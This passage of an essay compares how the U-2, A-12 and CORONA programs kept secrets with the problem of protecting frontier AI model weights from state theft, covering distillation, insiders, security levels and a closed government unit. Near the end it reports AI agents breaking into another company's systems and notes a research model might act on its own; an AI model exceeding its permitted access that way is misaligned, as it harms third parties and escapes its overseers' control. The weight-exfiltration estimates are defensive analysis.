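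The U.S. government disclosed much of the rest. In July 1964 President Johnson announced the SR-71 and its reconnaissance mission, which left little doubt about the purpose of the A-12, the CIA's version. In 1967 A-12s flew over North Vietnam, whose air defenses used Soviet missiles. After one flight that October, mechanics found a fragment in the aircraft's wing. By then Soviet advisers could probably estimate the A-12's speed and altitude from radar, but not what its camera could see.

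No theft of the A-12's design has come to light. The four known crash sites were in Nevada and Utah, out of Soviet reach. A fifth aircraft disappeared over the Pacific near the Philippines in June 1968, and searchers never found it.

The Skunk Works did lose an aircraft closely related to the A-12. This was the D-21, an unmanned jet built to photograph China while flying at three times the speed of sound. On its first mission, in November 1969, the drone failed to turn back and came down in the Soviet Union. Soviet engineers studied the wreckage and planned a similar aircraft but never built it. Ben Rich later wrote that in the 1980s a CIA official brought him a piece of the drone that the agency had obtained from the Soviet side. The Air Force had stopped using the drone by then, so the Soviets had gained little, but they had obtained Lockheed's materials through a faulty guidance system,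 without the help of a spy.

### What Moscow made of Discoverer

Soviet leaders were suspicious of American satellites from early on. At the Paris meeting in May 1960, President Charles de Gaulle reminded Khrushchev that a Soviet satellite was passing over France. Khrushchev replied that he objected to aircraft but did not mind satellites taking pictures. CORONA did not return any film until three months later.

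Soviet officials later took a harder line on satellite reconnaissance. In October 1960 a Soviet writer on international law attacked American plans for space espionage in a Moscow journal. In June 1962 Soviet diplomats asked the United Nations to declare that gathering intelligence by satellite was incompatible with the peaceful use of space. The first operational Zenit, a Soviet reconnaissance satellite, flew the following month. In 1963 the Soviet government dropped the demand, presumably because it would have banned its own satellites too.

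Soviet condemnations of spy satellites do not prove that the Soviets knew what Discoverer carried. The Air Force openly discussed SAMOS, so Soviet officials could have been referring to that program. But Soviet experts could track Discoverer's low polar orbit and count its capsules, and by 1962 they were flying a similar satellite themselves. By then, Soviet experts probably no longer believed the cover story that Discoverer was for biomedical research.

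Zenit does not appear to be a copy of CORONA. Unlike CORONA, it returned its cameras to Soviet soil along with the film, in one large sphere. The Soviets had recovered their first object from orbit on 20 August 1960, days after the Americans recovered theirs. Both countries already had rockets powerful enough to launch such a satellite, so knowing that the other side had one mattered more than having its drawings.

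### Two lost capsules

The Soviets' best known chance to obtain CORONA hardware came in April 1959, when a capsule came down near Spitsbergen. Soviet miners worked on the island under a treaty with Norway. American and Norwegian searchers found nothing, and people on the program long suspected that the miners had found the capsule first. No Soviet record or witness has confirmed this.

Even if the suspicion is right, the loss was small, because no CORONA camera had yet flown and the capsule held no film. Soviet engineers could have learned how General Electric protected it from the heat of reentry and how its parachute worked. They would have found little in it to contradict the story about biological research.

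In 1964, farm workers in Venezuela found a CORONA capsule built to carry film. It passed through several hands, and local people took parts of it before American officials arrived. The Soviet Union is not known to have obtained any of it. The program afterward labeled its capsules in several languages, offering a reward to anyone who returned one. The capsules already had a salt plug that dissolved after a day or two at sea, so that a capsule nobody picked up would sink before another country's ship could find it.

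### Hiding from a camera

Because a satellite's orbit is predictable, Soviet commanders who knew that CORONA carried a camera could move equipment indoors or stop a test until the satellite had passed. They did not need to know how sharp the pictures were, although knowing the resolution would have helped them decide which objects to hide. These precautions could reduce CORONA's value, so the camera was worth keeping secret even after the launches were public.

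Clouds and chance limited what such precautions could achieve, and CORONA kept photographing airfields and missile sites that were too large to hide. In May 1972, the month of the last CORONA launch, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting missile defenses. Each promised not to interfere with the other's "national technical means of verification", which included satellites, and not to deliberately conceal things from them. By then, each side benefited from the other knowing it was being watched.

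### Later losses at contractors

A leak in the next decade makes the contractors' good record look less secure. In 1974 TRW, a California company that built satellites for the CIA, hired Christopher Boyce, the 21-year-old son of a former FBI agent. He worked in a guarded vault where staff handled the satellite program's coded messages. From 1975 he passed documents on secret satellites, including some that intercepted radio signals, to a childhood friend, Andrew Daulton Lee, who sold the documents at the Soviet embassy in Mexico City.

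TRW had compartments, clearances and a locked room, much like those of CORONA's contractors. Keeping the access list short gave little protection against Boyce, who was on the list and, as a message clerk, had to handle everything that came in. Discipline in the vault had also slipped, and employees drank there during working hours. The sales went on for more than a year, until Mexican police arrested Lee outside the embassy in January 1977 for reasons unrelated to satellites. His film led investigators to Boyce.

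William Bell, a radar engineer at Hughes Aircraft, sold documents to a Polish intelligence officer until 1981, and the FBI learned of him from a defector. In 1984 Thomas Cavanagh, an engineer at Northrop, tried to sell secrets of the company's stealth bomber to FBI agents posing as Soviets. In 1986 a congressional committee found that Lockheed's Skunk Works could not account for a large number of classified documents on its stealth work, though nobody showed that a foreign government had obtained them.

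The government was no better than its contractors at keeping secrets. In 1978 William Kampiles, a former CIA clerk, sold the Soviets the manual for a newer photographic satellite for $3,000. He was caught after he told a CIA acquaintance about his Soviet contacts.

The contractors of the 1950s may have been more careful, or secrets may have been easier to keep then. Their programs were new, the groups were smaller and many of the engineers had worked on secret projects during the war. A security officer in 1974 could copy the rules used for CORONA but could not give new employees the attitudes of the people who had followed them. Boyce, who joined TRW the year Richard Nixon resigned, said he had become disillusioned with his own government.

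### Why silence in the files proves little

Soviet detection of the flights is much better documented than Soviet spying on the projects. American stations could overhear Soviet radar crews following a U-2, and Soviet diplomats sent written protests. A spy who is never caught leaves no court case, the service that ran him has every reason to keep its files closed, and American stations could not overhear an engineer in Moscow reading a stolen drawing.

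The size of this gap depends on how often investigators discover a theft. Suppose the estimated chance that the Soviets stole a design is 20 percent before anyone looks at the evidence. If investigators discover half of all thefts, finding no evidence should lower the estimate to about 11 percent (0.1 divided by 0.9). If they discover only one in five, it should fall only to about 17 percent. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why finding no evidence is weak reassurance when investigators rarely catch spies. The cases above came to light through a defector, an indiscreet remark and a policeman in Mexico City, which suggests that luck played a large part.

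Two kinds of evidence provide a partial check for undetected thefts from these programs. The Soviet archives and memoirs that have become available since 1991 have confirmed other thefts, above all from the Manhattan Project, but the GRU's files remain closed. The second kind is what Soviet engineers built. They used a stolen design to build a close copy of an American atomic bomb in 1949, but their work on a U-2 copy began with a wreck, and their satellite differed from CORONA. This makes a large undetected theft from these programs less likely, though a small one, such as a performance figure passed to a missile designer, might have left no visible trace.

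### The end of CORONA's secrecy

The US government voluntarily disclosed CORONA's remaining secrets. President Jimmy Carter confirmed in 1978 that the United States used photographic satellites, and the government admitted in 1992 that the NRO existed. In February 1995 President Bill Clinton ordered the release of more than 800,000 images from CORONA and two related programs. The satellites had been out of service for over twenty years, and scientists wanted the images to study environmental change. That May the NRO, the Smithsonian's air and space museum and the National Space Club held a public celebration, and the CIA honored 48 of the program's pioneers.

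The table measures each period from presidential approval. A secret that has no known loss may still have failed without anyone outside Moscow knowing.

| Secret | U-2 (approved November 1954) | A-12 (approved 1958) | CORONA (approved February 1958) |
|---|---|---|---|
| It exists | 17 months, until NACA's announcement in May 1956 | Between five and six years, until the "A-11" announcement in February 1964 | 10 months, until the Discoverer announcement in December 1958 |
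| What it is for | Under 20 months, until the Soviet protest of July 1956 | About six years, until the SR-71 announcement in July 1964 | Suspected by the early 1960s; officially secret for 37 years |
| How well it performs | Height partly known from 1956 or 1957; the rest held about 5½ years, until the 1960 crash | Partly disclosed in 1964; no known loss of the full figures before retirement in 1968 | No known loss before the 1995 release |
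| How to build it | About 5½ years, until the 1960 crash; an earlier leak is alleged but unproven | No known loss; a related drone came down in the Soviet Union in 1969 | No known loss of the camera; the Soviets may have found an empty capsule in 1959 |

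## Are these programs a good precedent for private AI laboratories?

How long Lockheed kept its designs from Moscow matters again because of the fear that a rival state could steal an advanced AI model. Frontier AI laboratories are the companies that train the most capable current models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A trained model consists mainly of its weights, a file of learned numbers, and anyone who copies the file can run the model. If one of these companies trained a model that could do most of the work of AI research, the company could run thousands of copies of it and improve its next model much faster. A rival state that stole the weights could do the same on its own computers without paying for the research, and the company might never notice the theft.

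The argument that the U-2, the A-12 and CORONA are a closer precedent for this problem than the Manhattan Project depends on four claims:

1. Frontier AI laboratories are private companies, as Lockheed was, whereas the state ran the Manhattan Project.
2. The Cold War contractors kept their designs from a capable and hostile state.
3. They did so through a way of organizing work that a private company can adopt.
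4. AI laboratories can adopt it in time.

The precedent holds only if all four are true, and the claim about time is the hardest to defend.

### Companies and the atomic bomb

Private companies did much of the work on the atomic bomb too. DuPont, the chemical company, designed, built and ran the plutonium works at Hanford, Washington, for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. Tennessee Eastman ran one of the uranium plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and its parent company, Eastman Kodak, later made the film for the U-2 and CORONA. In 1946 General Electric, which later built CORONA's capsule, took over Hanford from DuPont. The University of California held the contract for the laboratory at Los Alamos, where physicists designed the bomb.

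Ownership is a better basis for comparison. The government owned both the plant and the plutonium at Hanford, which DuPont ran, but only the aircraft at Lockheed's plant in Burbank. A frontier AI laboratory owns its weights and owns or rents its computers, and the government is one of its many customers. Lockheed was therefore more like an AI laboratory than DuPont was, though Lockheed was much less independent than one.

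That independence matters when a company disagrees with the government. *These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026) describes how Anthropic demanded assurances early in 2026 that its products would not be used for domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. The Pentagon barred federal agencies and contractors from doing business with the company, and Anthropic sued. Lockheed could have turned down the U-2 in 1954, when its managers were reluctant. Once it had accepted, it had no say in where the aircraft flew and no other buyer for it.

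### The contractors' record beside the Manhattan Project's

Soviet spies took about 10,000 pages of technical material out of the Manhattan Project. Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, two physicists at Los Alamos, separately handed over the plutonium bomb design that the Soviet Union copied for its first test in 1949. No comparable leak from the three reconnaissance programs has come to light, so at first sight the private contractors kept their secrets much better.

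Private ownership probably had little to do with these programs being more secure against spies than the Manhattan Project. Russell McNutt, who gave Soviet intelligence plans of a plant at Oak Ridge, worked for a private engineering firm. Tschirhart and Stockton (2025), in *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*, write that the FBI rigorously checked the backgrounds of all of the nearly 129,000 people on the Manhattan Project at its peak. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do any intellectual work a person can.) But Klaus Fuchs, a former Communist Party activist, came with a British team, and American officials relied on British assurances about him. Fuchs and Theodore Hall spied out of political conviction, when the Soviet Union was an American ally. By the time Lockheed started on the U-2, Fuchs had confessed and the United States had executed Julius and Ethel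 Rosenberg for conspiracy to commit espionage. Security officers knew what to look for, and Moscow had fewer sympathizers to recruit.

The Skunk Works may also have lost one of its designs. Alexander Feklisov, the Soviet intelligence officer who handled Julius Rosenberg, later said that Rosenberg's recruit William Perl, who worked for the federal aeronautics agency NACA, had supplied a full set of drawings for the P-80, the production version of Johnson's first jet fighter. If Feklisov was right, Johnson's small team and dislike of paperwork could not protect drawings once another organization had copies.

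These programs are a modest precedent for private AI laboratories. A few private contractors kept their designs secret for several years, but they did so in a favorable decade and with the CIA running their security. No case from these programs shows how well a contractor would have kept secrets without the CIA.

### What a company can copy by itself

An AI laboratory can copy some of these programs' methods without anyone's permission. It can fence off a building, keep a list of who may enter, and store its weights on machines that few employees can access. Sella Nevo, lead author of a RAND report on protecting AI models, told Tschirhart and Stockton that most of the work in the laboratories does not require direct access to a frontier model's weights. Similarly, metalworkers in Sunnyvale made parts for CORONA without knowing about the camera.

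The state gave Lockheed secret money, test sites, presidential authority and security vetting, which a private laboratory cannot supply for itself. A company can call an applicant's former employers, but it has no access to FBI files or to what American spies know about foreign recruiters. The law gives companies some help, since stealing trade secrets to benefit a foreign government has been a federal crime since 1996. According to Mint's *AI national security threat*, a court convicted a former Google engineer in January 2026 of stealing thousands of pages of AI secrets to benefit China. But this law punishes thieves after they are caught, while the CIA's Office of Security decided in advance who could see the drawings.

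The biggest difference is in who must pay for security and who can insist on it. The CIA made the security decisions for the U-2 and covered their cost, so Lockheed did not have to choose between protecting the plane and selling it. AI companies pay for their own security while they race one another, so each precaution that slows research puts them at a commercial disadvantage. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) reports a former OpenAI researcher's view that the company's leaders expected a light penalty at most for bad security and feared losing the race if they tightened it. He said this was only a guess, but the incentive he described is real.

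Washington's main agreement with the companies does not close the gap. On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary document. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*, it sets out four layers of control:

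- controls on what the models can do, including checks that they do not hack other systems
- an internal team that tests those controls
- an outside auditor or evaluator
- a committee of the company's board

The government cannot enforce the accord, though its terms could later become law. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord names no common auditor and no single testing method. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Neither newspaper's summary mentions protecting model weights from theft. By contrast, one agency had primary responsibility for the U-2's secrecy.

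AI companies already do classified work, but most of it protects the government's secrets rather than the companies' model weights. Under a 2024 deal, Palantir and Amazon Web Services ran Anthropic's Claude on the Defense Department's classified networks, where it was one of the few approved models. This was meant to let officials use a commercial model without exposing government documents to its maker or to uncleared colleagues. German describes the usual method, in which the documents stay in a separate, secure library. The system looks up only the ones that a particular analyst may see and passes them to the model, which answers the question and keeps no record. This does nothing to secure the copy of the weights that the company uses for everyone else.

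### Guarding a file instead of an aircraft

| | Lockheed and the U-2, 1955 | A frontier AI laboratory, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | The CIA, with the Air Force | Millions of people, companies and government offices |
| People near the secret | 81 on the project staff in Burbank, more at suppliers | Thousands of employees, though few need to read the weights |
| Public products | None of this kind | Models that almost anybody can question over the internet |
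| Vetting of staff | The CIA | The company |
| Routes for a thief | A person, a document or a wreck | The same kinds of people and documents, and a computer network reachable from abroad |
| What the thief needs next | Factories, materials and years | Suitable computers |

A Soviet officer who wanted the U-2's drawings in 1955 needed somebody in or near Burbank. A thief targeting an AI laboratory today can try from another country, many times a day, without putting an agent at risk. Tschirhart and Stockton describe state hacking groups of 1,000 people or more. These groups also include officers who recruit employees, specialists who tamper with equipment before delivery, and others who study a building's power use and electromagnetic emissions for clues about the models inside.

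The file is also easy to carry. If the weights take up two terabytes, a plausible size, a thief could copy them over a one-gigabit-per-second connection in about four and a half hours, and a disk that holds them fits in a pocket. If the machines that store the weights can send out no more than 10 megabits per second, the same copy takes about 18 days, which gives the security staff time to notice. Such limits serve the same purpose as a guard at the gate, and a company can install them without government help.

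Aircraft drawings were much less useful to a thief than model weights would be. Beriev's engineers had most of a U-2 to work from and never finished their copy. Someone who steals weights doesn't need a factory, only enough of the right chips. However, a state with a tenth of the laboratory's computers could run only about a tenth as many copies of the model. And whereas the U-2 stayed useful over the Soviet Union for nearly four years, a stolen model goes out of date when the laboratory trains a better one, perhaps within months. This would protect the laboratory less if the model could automate research, since the thief could use it to help develop a successor.

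#### Copying a model by asking it questions

A rival can copy much of a public model's behavior without access to its weights. In distillation, a developer sends a model a very large number of questions and trains a second model on the answers. In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) accused six China-based companies of doing this on an industrial scale to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Kelley's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) quotes the agencies calling the tactics "aggressive, malicious, and targeted". Anthropic's own report that month accused Chinese developers including Moonshot and DeepSeek, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance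 and weapons* (2026).

The 1950s had no equivalent of distillation, in which a new model is trained on another model's outputs. A Soviet engineer could not have built Baker's lens from the photographs it took, even if the CIA had sold them to order. Tschirhart and Stockton describe distillation as a partial reconstruction of the weights, but the copy's weights differ from the original's, and the copy is usually weaker. They also mention that researchers extracted parts of one OpenAI model's weights through its public interface. Nevo told them that nobody yet has a reliable way to put a model online and be sure that users cannot extract secrets from it, whereas cryptographers have spent decades testing whether heavy use of a key reveals it.

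The distillation campaigns are also a little evidence against the claim that state hackers were regularly stealing leading models' weights. Harris and Harris attribute this claim to anonymous laboratory insiders and conclude that the Chinese Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated every American frontier laboratory, though they were arguing for a government project. If Chinese companies had the weights of the best American models, six of them would have had little reason to spend so much effort on questioning those models. The inference is weak because the Chinese state could have stolen weights without sharing them, but it is similar to the reasoning about the KGB and the U-2, where Soviet engineers behaved as if they had no drawings.

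#### The people inside

Lockheed could hire from a local workforce in which many engineers had done secret work during the war, whereas AI laboratories recruit worldwide. Tschirhart and Stockton cite an estimate that nearly half of top AI researchers are originally from China, and note that investigators might be unable to complete the usual government checks on many of them. Harris and Harris call this an insider threat because the Chinese state pressures people with relatives in China.

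Excluding these researchers would also do harm, and the best-known example comes from the 1950s. Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket scientist at the California Institute of Technology, lost his security clearance in 1950 on suspicion of communist ties. The United States let him leave in 1955, and he took his expertise to China, where he went on to lead the country's missile program.

Nationality is a poor guide to who will steal secrets. Christopher Boyce, who sold TRW's satellite secrets, was the son of an FBI agent. In October 2026 federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer, a Saudi citizen with permanent residence in the United States. According to Mint, prosecutors allege that he hid an audio recorder behind the television in an executive conference room. The allegation does not involve China, and a company that watched only its Chinese staff would have missed him.

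AI researchers also speak more freely than Johnson's engineers did. They publish papers, change employers and criticize their companies in public. This openness makes secrets harder to keep, but it has also exposed weak security. Leopold Aschenbrenner, an OpenAI researcher, wrote an internal memo criticizing the company's protection against spies. OpenAI later fired him, allegedly for leaking. One researcher told Harris and Harris that laboratories were trying to crack down on employees they suspected of talking to the government. At the Hiller plant, a worker worried about security could speak to government staff in the same building.

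### The position in December 2026

Nevo and his colleagues at RAND, the organization whose satellite studies preceded CORONA, define five levels of security for AI models. The first is enough to stop amateur hackers. The third should stop criminals and other attackers without a government behind them, and the fifth is meant to stop the best state spy services when they prioritize a target. Nevo thinks a Manhattan Project for AI would need the fifth level.

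On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below the third. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* notes that the newspaper cited two people familiar with the matter and that Reuters could not verify the report. It is believable partly because Anthropic had said something similar in a risk report that August. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026), the company acknowledged that its security was not enough against sophisticated insiders or government hackers using advanced techniques. Anthropic added that no other leading developer had reached the necessary level either, a claim that helps its reputation and is harder to check.

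Brianna Rosen, a former White House national security official who has studied both companies, told the *Financial Times* that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Better protection would mean cutting systems off from outside networks, controlling suppliers more tightly and restricting what employees can see. She expects these steps to slow the companies down, and she wants the government to give them classified assessments of the threat. Anne Neuberger, who led intelligence operations at the NSA, wants the government to go further and require the laboratories to do more to protect their systems.

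The first clear case of a state secret that began inside AI companies also came that week. On 2 December the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director announced that several AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some encryption in current use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026), but the NSA told the operators of the most sensitive government networks to hurry their move to newer encryption. The companies supported the call to upgrade (PBS News, *Tech companies back U.S. call to upgrade encryption systems*, 2026). *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of conflicting warnings that unsettled the markets before the laboratories confirmed the flaws and said they were working with the administration.

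Of the four secrets, the agencies disclosed that the discoveries exist and what they are good for, but not how the methods work. This was sensible, since users cannot replace weak encryption unless somebody warns them. But rival mathematicians now know there is something to find, and the methods are presumably stored on the computers of companies that, according to the newspaper, could not stop a determined state.

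Harris and Harris wrote in April 2025 that the government did not really know what was going on in the AI laboratories, and that Beijing might know more. Twenty months later the companies were bringing discoveries to the NSA, which weakens that complaint. But they chose to do so, whereas Bissell had his own officer at Lockheed's CORONA plant.

#### How much time is left

The CIA and Lockheed took about ten months to set up the U-2's controls, and the CORONA project went from public cancellation to covert contract in sixty days. These short timelines are a misleading guide to how quickly an AI laboratory could change, because in both cases the staff were protecting something that did not yet exist.

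A laboratory that decides to protect its models today already has thousands of employees, a network connected to the internet and customers who expect an answer in seconds. Government background checks alone can take months or years. Harris and Harris expect many of their recommended measures to take months to years of technical work, and replacing Chinese-made parts in American data centers to take years. When they wrote, many people in Silicon Valley thought AI would be able to automate most software engineering within a year. If the companies' own forecasts are roughly right, they could build a model worth stealing before they are able to secure it.

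### A closed unit inside a laboratory

The U-2 and CORONA suggest a shortcut, in which a company builds a small secret organization inside itself and otherwise stays as it is. For example, a laboratory could train two equally capable models and sell the first to the public. A unit of about 80 people would train the second for a single government customer, on its own computers in a guarded building with no outside connection, and would never release it.

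| Secret | Closed unit | Model sold to the public |
|---|---|---|
| It exists | Perhaps a year or two, since the building, the chips and the missing colleagues are all visible | None, since the company advertises it |
| What it is for | Partly; outsiders could guess | None |
| How well it performs | Probably, if few people see the results | Customers measure it within days |
| How to build it | The weights, if the isolation works; the methods only as long as staff stay quiet | The weights, as far as an online service can be secured; rivals can imitate the behavior |

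The closed unit could use an existing program as cover, as CORONA did. Laboratories train many models that they never sell, so an extra one need not attract attention. In August 2026 Anthropic chose to disclose, in a report on risk, an unreleased model stronger than the ones it sold, "Model 2". The company told Axios that it trains many exploratory versions it does not intend to release (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). Gilpatric's 1962 reasoning about satellites applies here, since a secret model is easiest to hide among many others that nobody announces. A unit that hid its model completely would have to leave it out of risk reports, and the public would know less about the most dangerous systems than about the ordinary ones.

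Having few users makes theft over a network much harder. Suppose each of the 80 people takes one megabyte of the model's text out of the building a day, roughly a long book. If the building's machines cannot send out more than that, a thief would need about 68 years to extract a two-terabyte file. A public model with 10 million users, each receiving 10 kilobytes a day, sends out enough data to hide the same file in 20 days. These numbers are invented, but the gap is wide enough that the conclusion does not depend on their exact values. The limit would not stop an employee from carrying out a disk, so the unit would still need guards, searches and a short list of people with access.

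The precedent is weakest on the flow of information between the secret unit and the rest of the company. CORONA's closed plant took ordinary parts from Sunnyvale and sent nothing secret back, and Lockheed lost nothing by keeping its best work on the U-2 off the commercial market. An AI unit would produce ideas for better models, and its parent company would badly want to use them in its products. Using them would reveal the methods to employees outside the unit and let rivals begin to imitate the improved models. Otherwise, the company would be paying for two research programs while keeping the better results from its customers. Only the government could make up that loss, and a large model can cost billions of dollars, far more than Dulles ever had in his reserve fund.

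Compartments inside the unit would also be harder to maintain than at Lockheed. A model that does research works best when it can read all of the unit's code and results, which is more than Johnson would have let any one supplier see. Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst who runs an AI company, told German that compartmentalization "goes out the window" when every analyst's assistant has access to all the secrets. The model might also act on its own, a risk the builders of the U-2 did not face with their aircraft. In July 2026, according to Mint, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another technology company.

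On balance, the closed unit could keep the weights and performance figures secret much better than a public laboratory can, and this part of the precedent still applies. It would depend on a government willing to pay, to vet the staff and to accept a product nobody else may use. It would not protect the company's first model, which would still be on the market with nearly the same abilities, whereas Lockheed was not selling a near equivalent of the U-2 commercially.

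### Who makes the comparison

Most people who want a government project cite the Manhattan Project as a precedent. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a similar project for AGI. Harris and Harris, who run the consulting firm Gladstone AI, interviewed more than 100 specialists about how a national project might work. They ask whether the government should nationalize the laboratories or hire them as contractors, and the second option is the Lockheed model. In his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner predicted a government project by 2027 or 2028, with a few hundred researchers moving to a secure site. He thought it might resemble the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin more than an outright takeover.

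Another group expects ordinary defense contracting and sees no need for anything like Los Alamos. They compare AI to electricity or jet engines, which armies depend on and private companies sell to everybody. On this view, a government can leave most of the industry open and keep only the last steps secret, when somebody combines the general product with secret data and equipment. The U-2, for example, used the same J57 engine as Air Force bombers. The Defense Department has so far bought AI in much the same way. But the argument assumes that a general model is harmless until somebody adds the secret part. The encryption discoveries count against this, because the AI companies made them without using a military customer's secrets.

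Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in 2025 that a crash project for AI would be impossible to hide and would push China toward sabotage. CORONA's history supports the first claim, because the US government could hide the satellite's camera but not the launches.

Dean Ball, a researcher at George Mason University when he spoke to Tschirhart and Stockton, doubted that the best engineers would agree to live in rural North Dakota when they could join a startup. His objection applies better to Los Alamos than to Lockheed, whose designers worked in Burbank and lived at home. The people who had to be in Nevada flew back every Friday. Nevo similarly says that the fifth security level would restrict only the small groups working directly on the frontier models.

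A harder objection is that fewer people can catch mistakes in secret work. On the day of the *Financial Times* report, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, warned against letting AI systems improve themselves without human oversight and called for independent evaluators to have access to developers' internal systems. Outsiders can work inside a secret program, as Drell's panel did for CORONA, but the officials in charge of the program chose that panel. Under the White House accord, each AI company can choose its own auditor.
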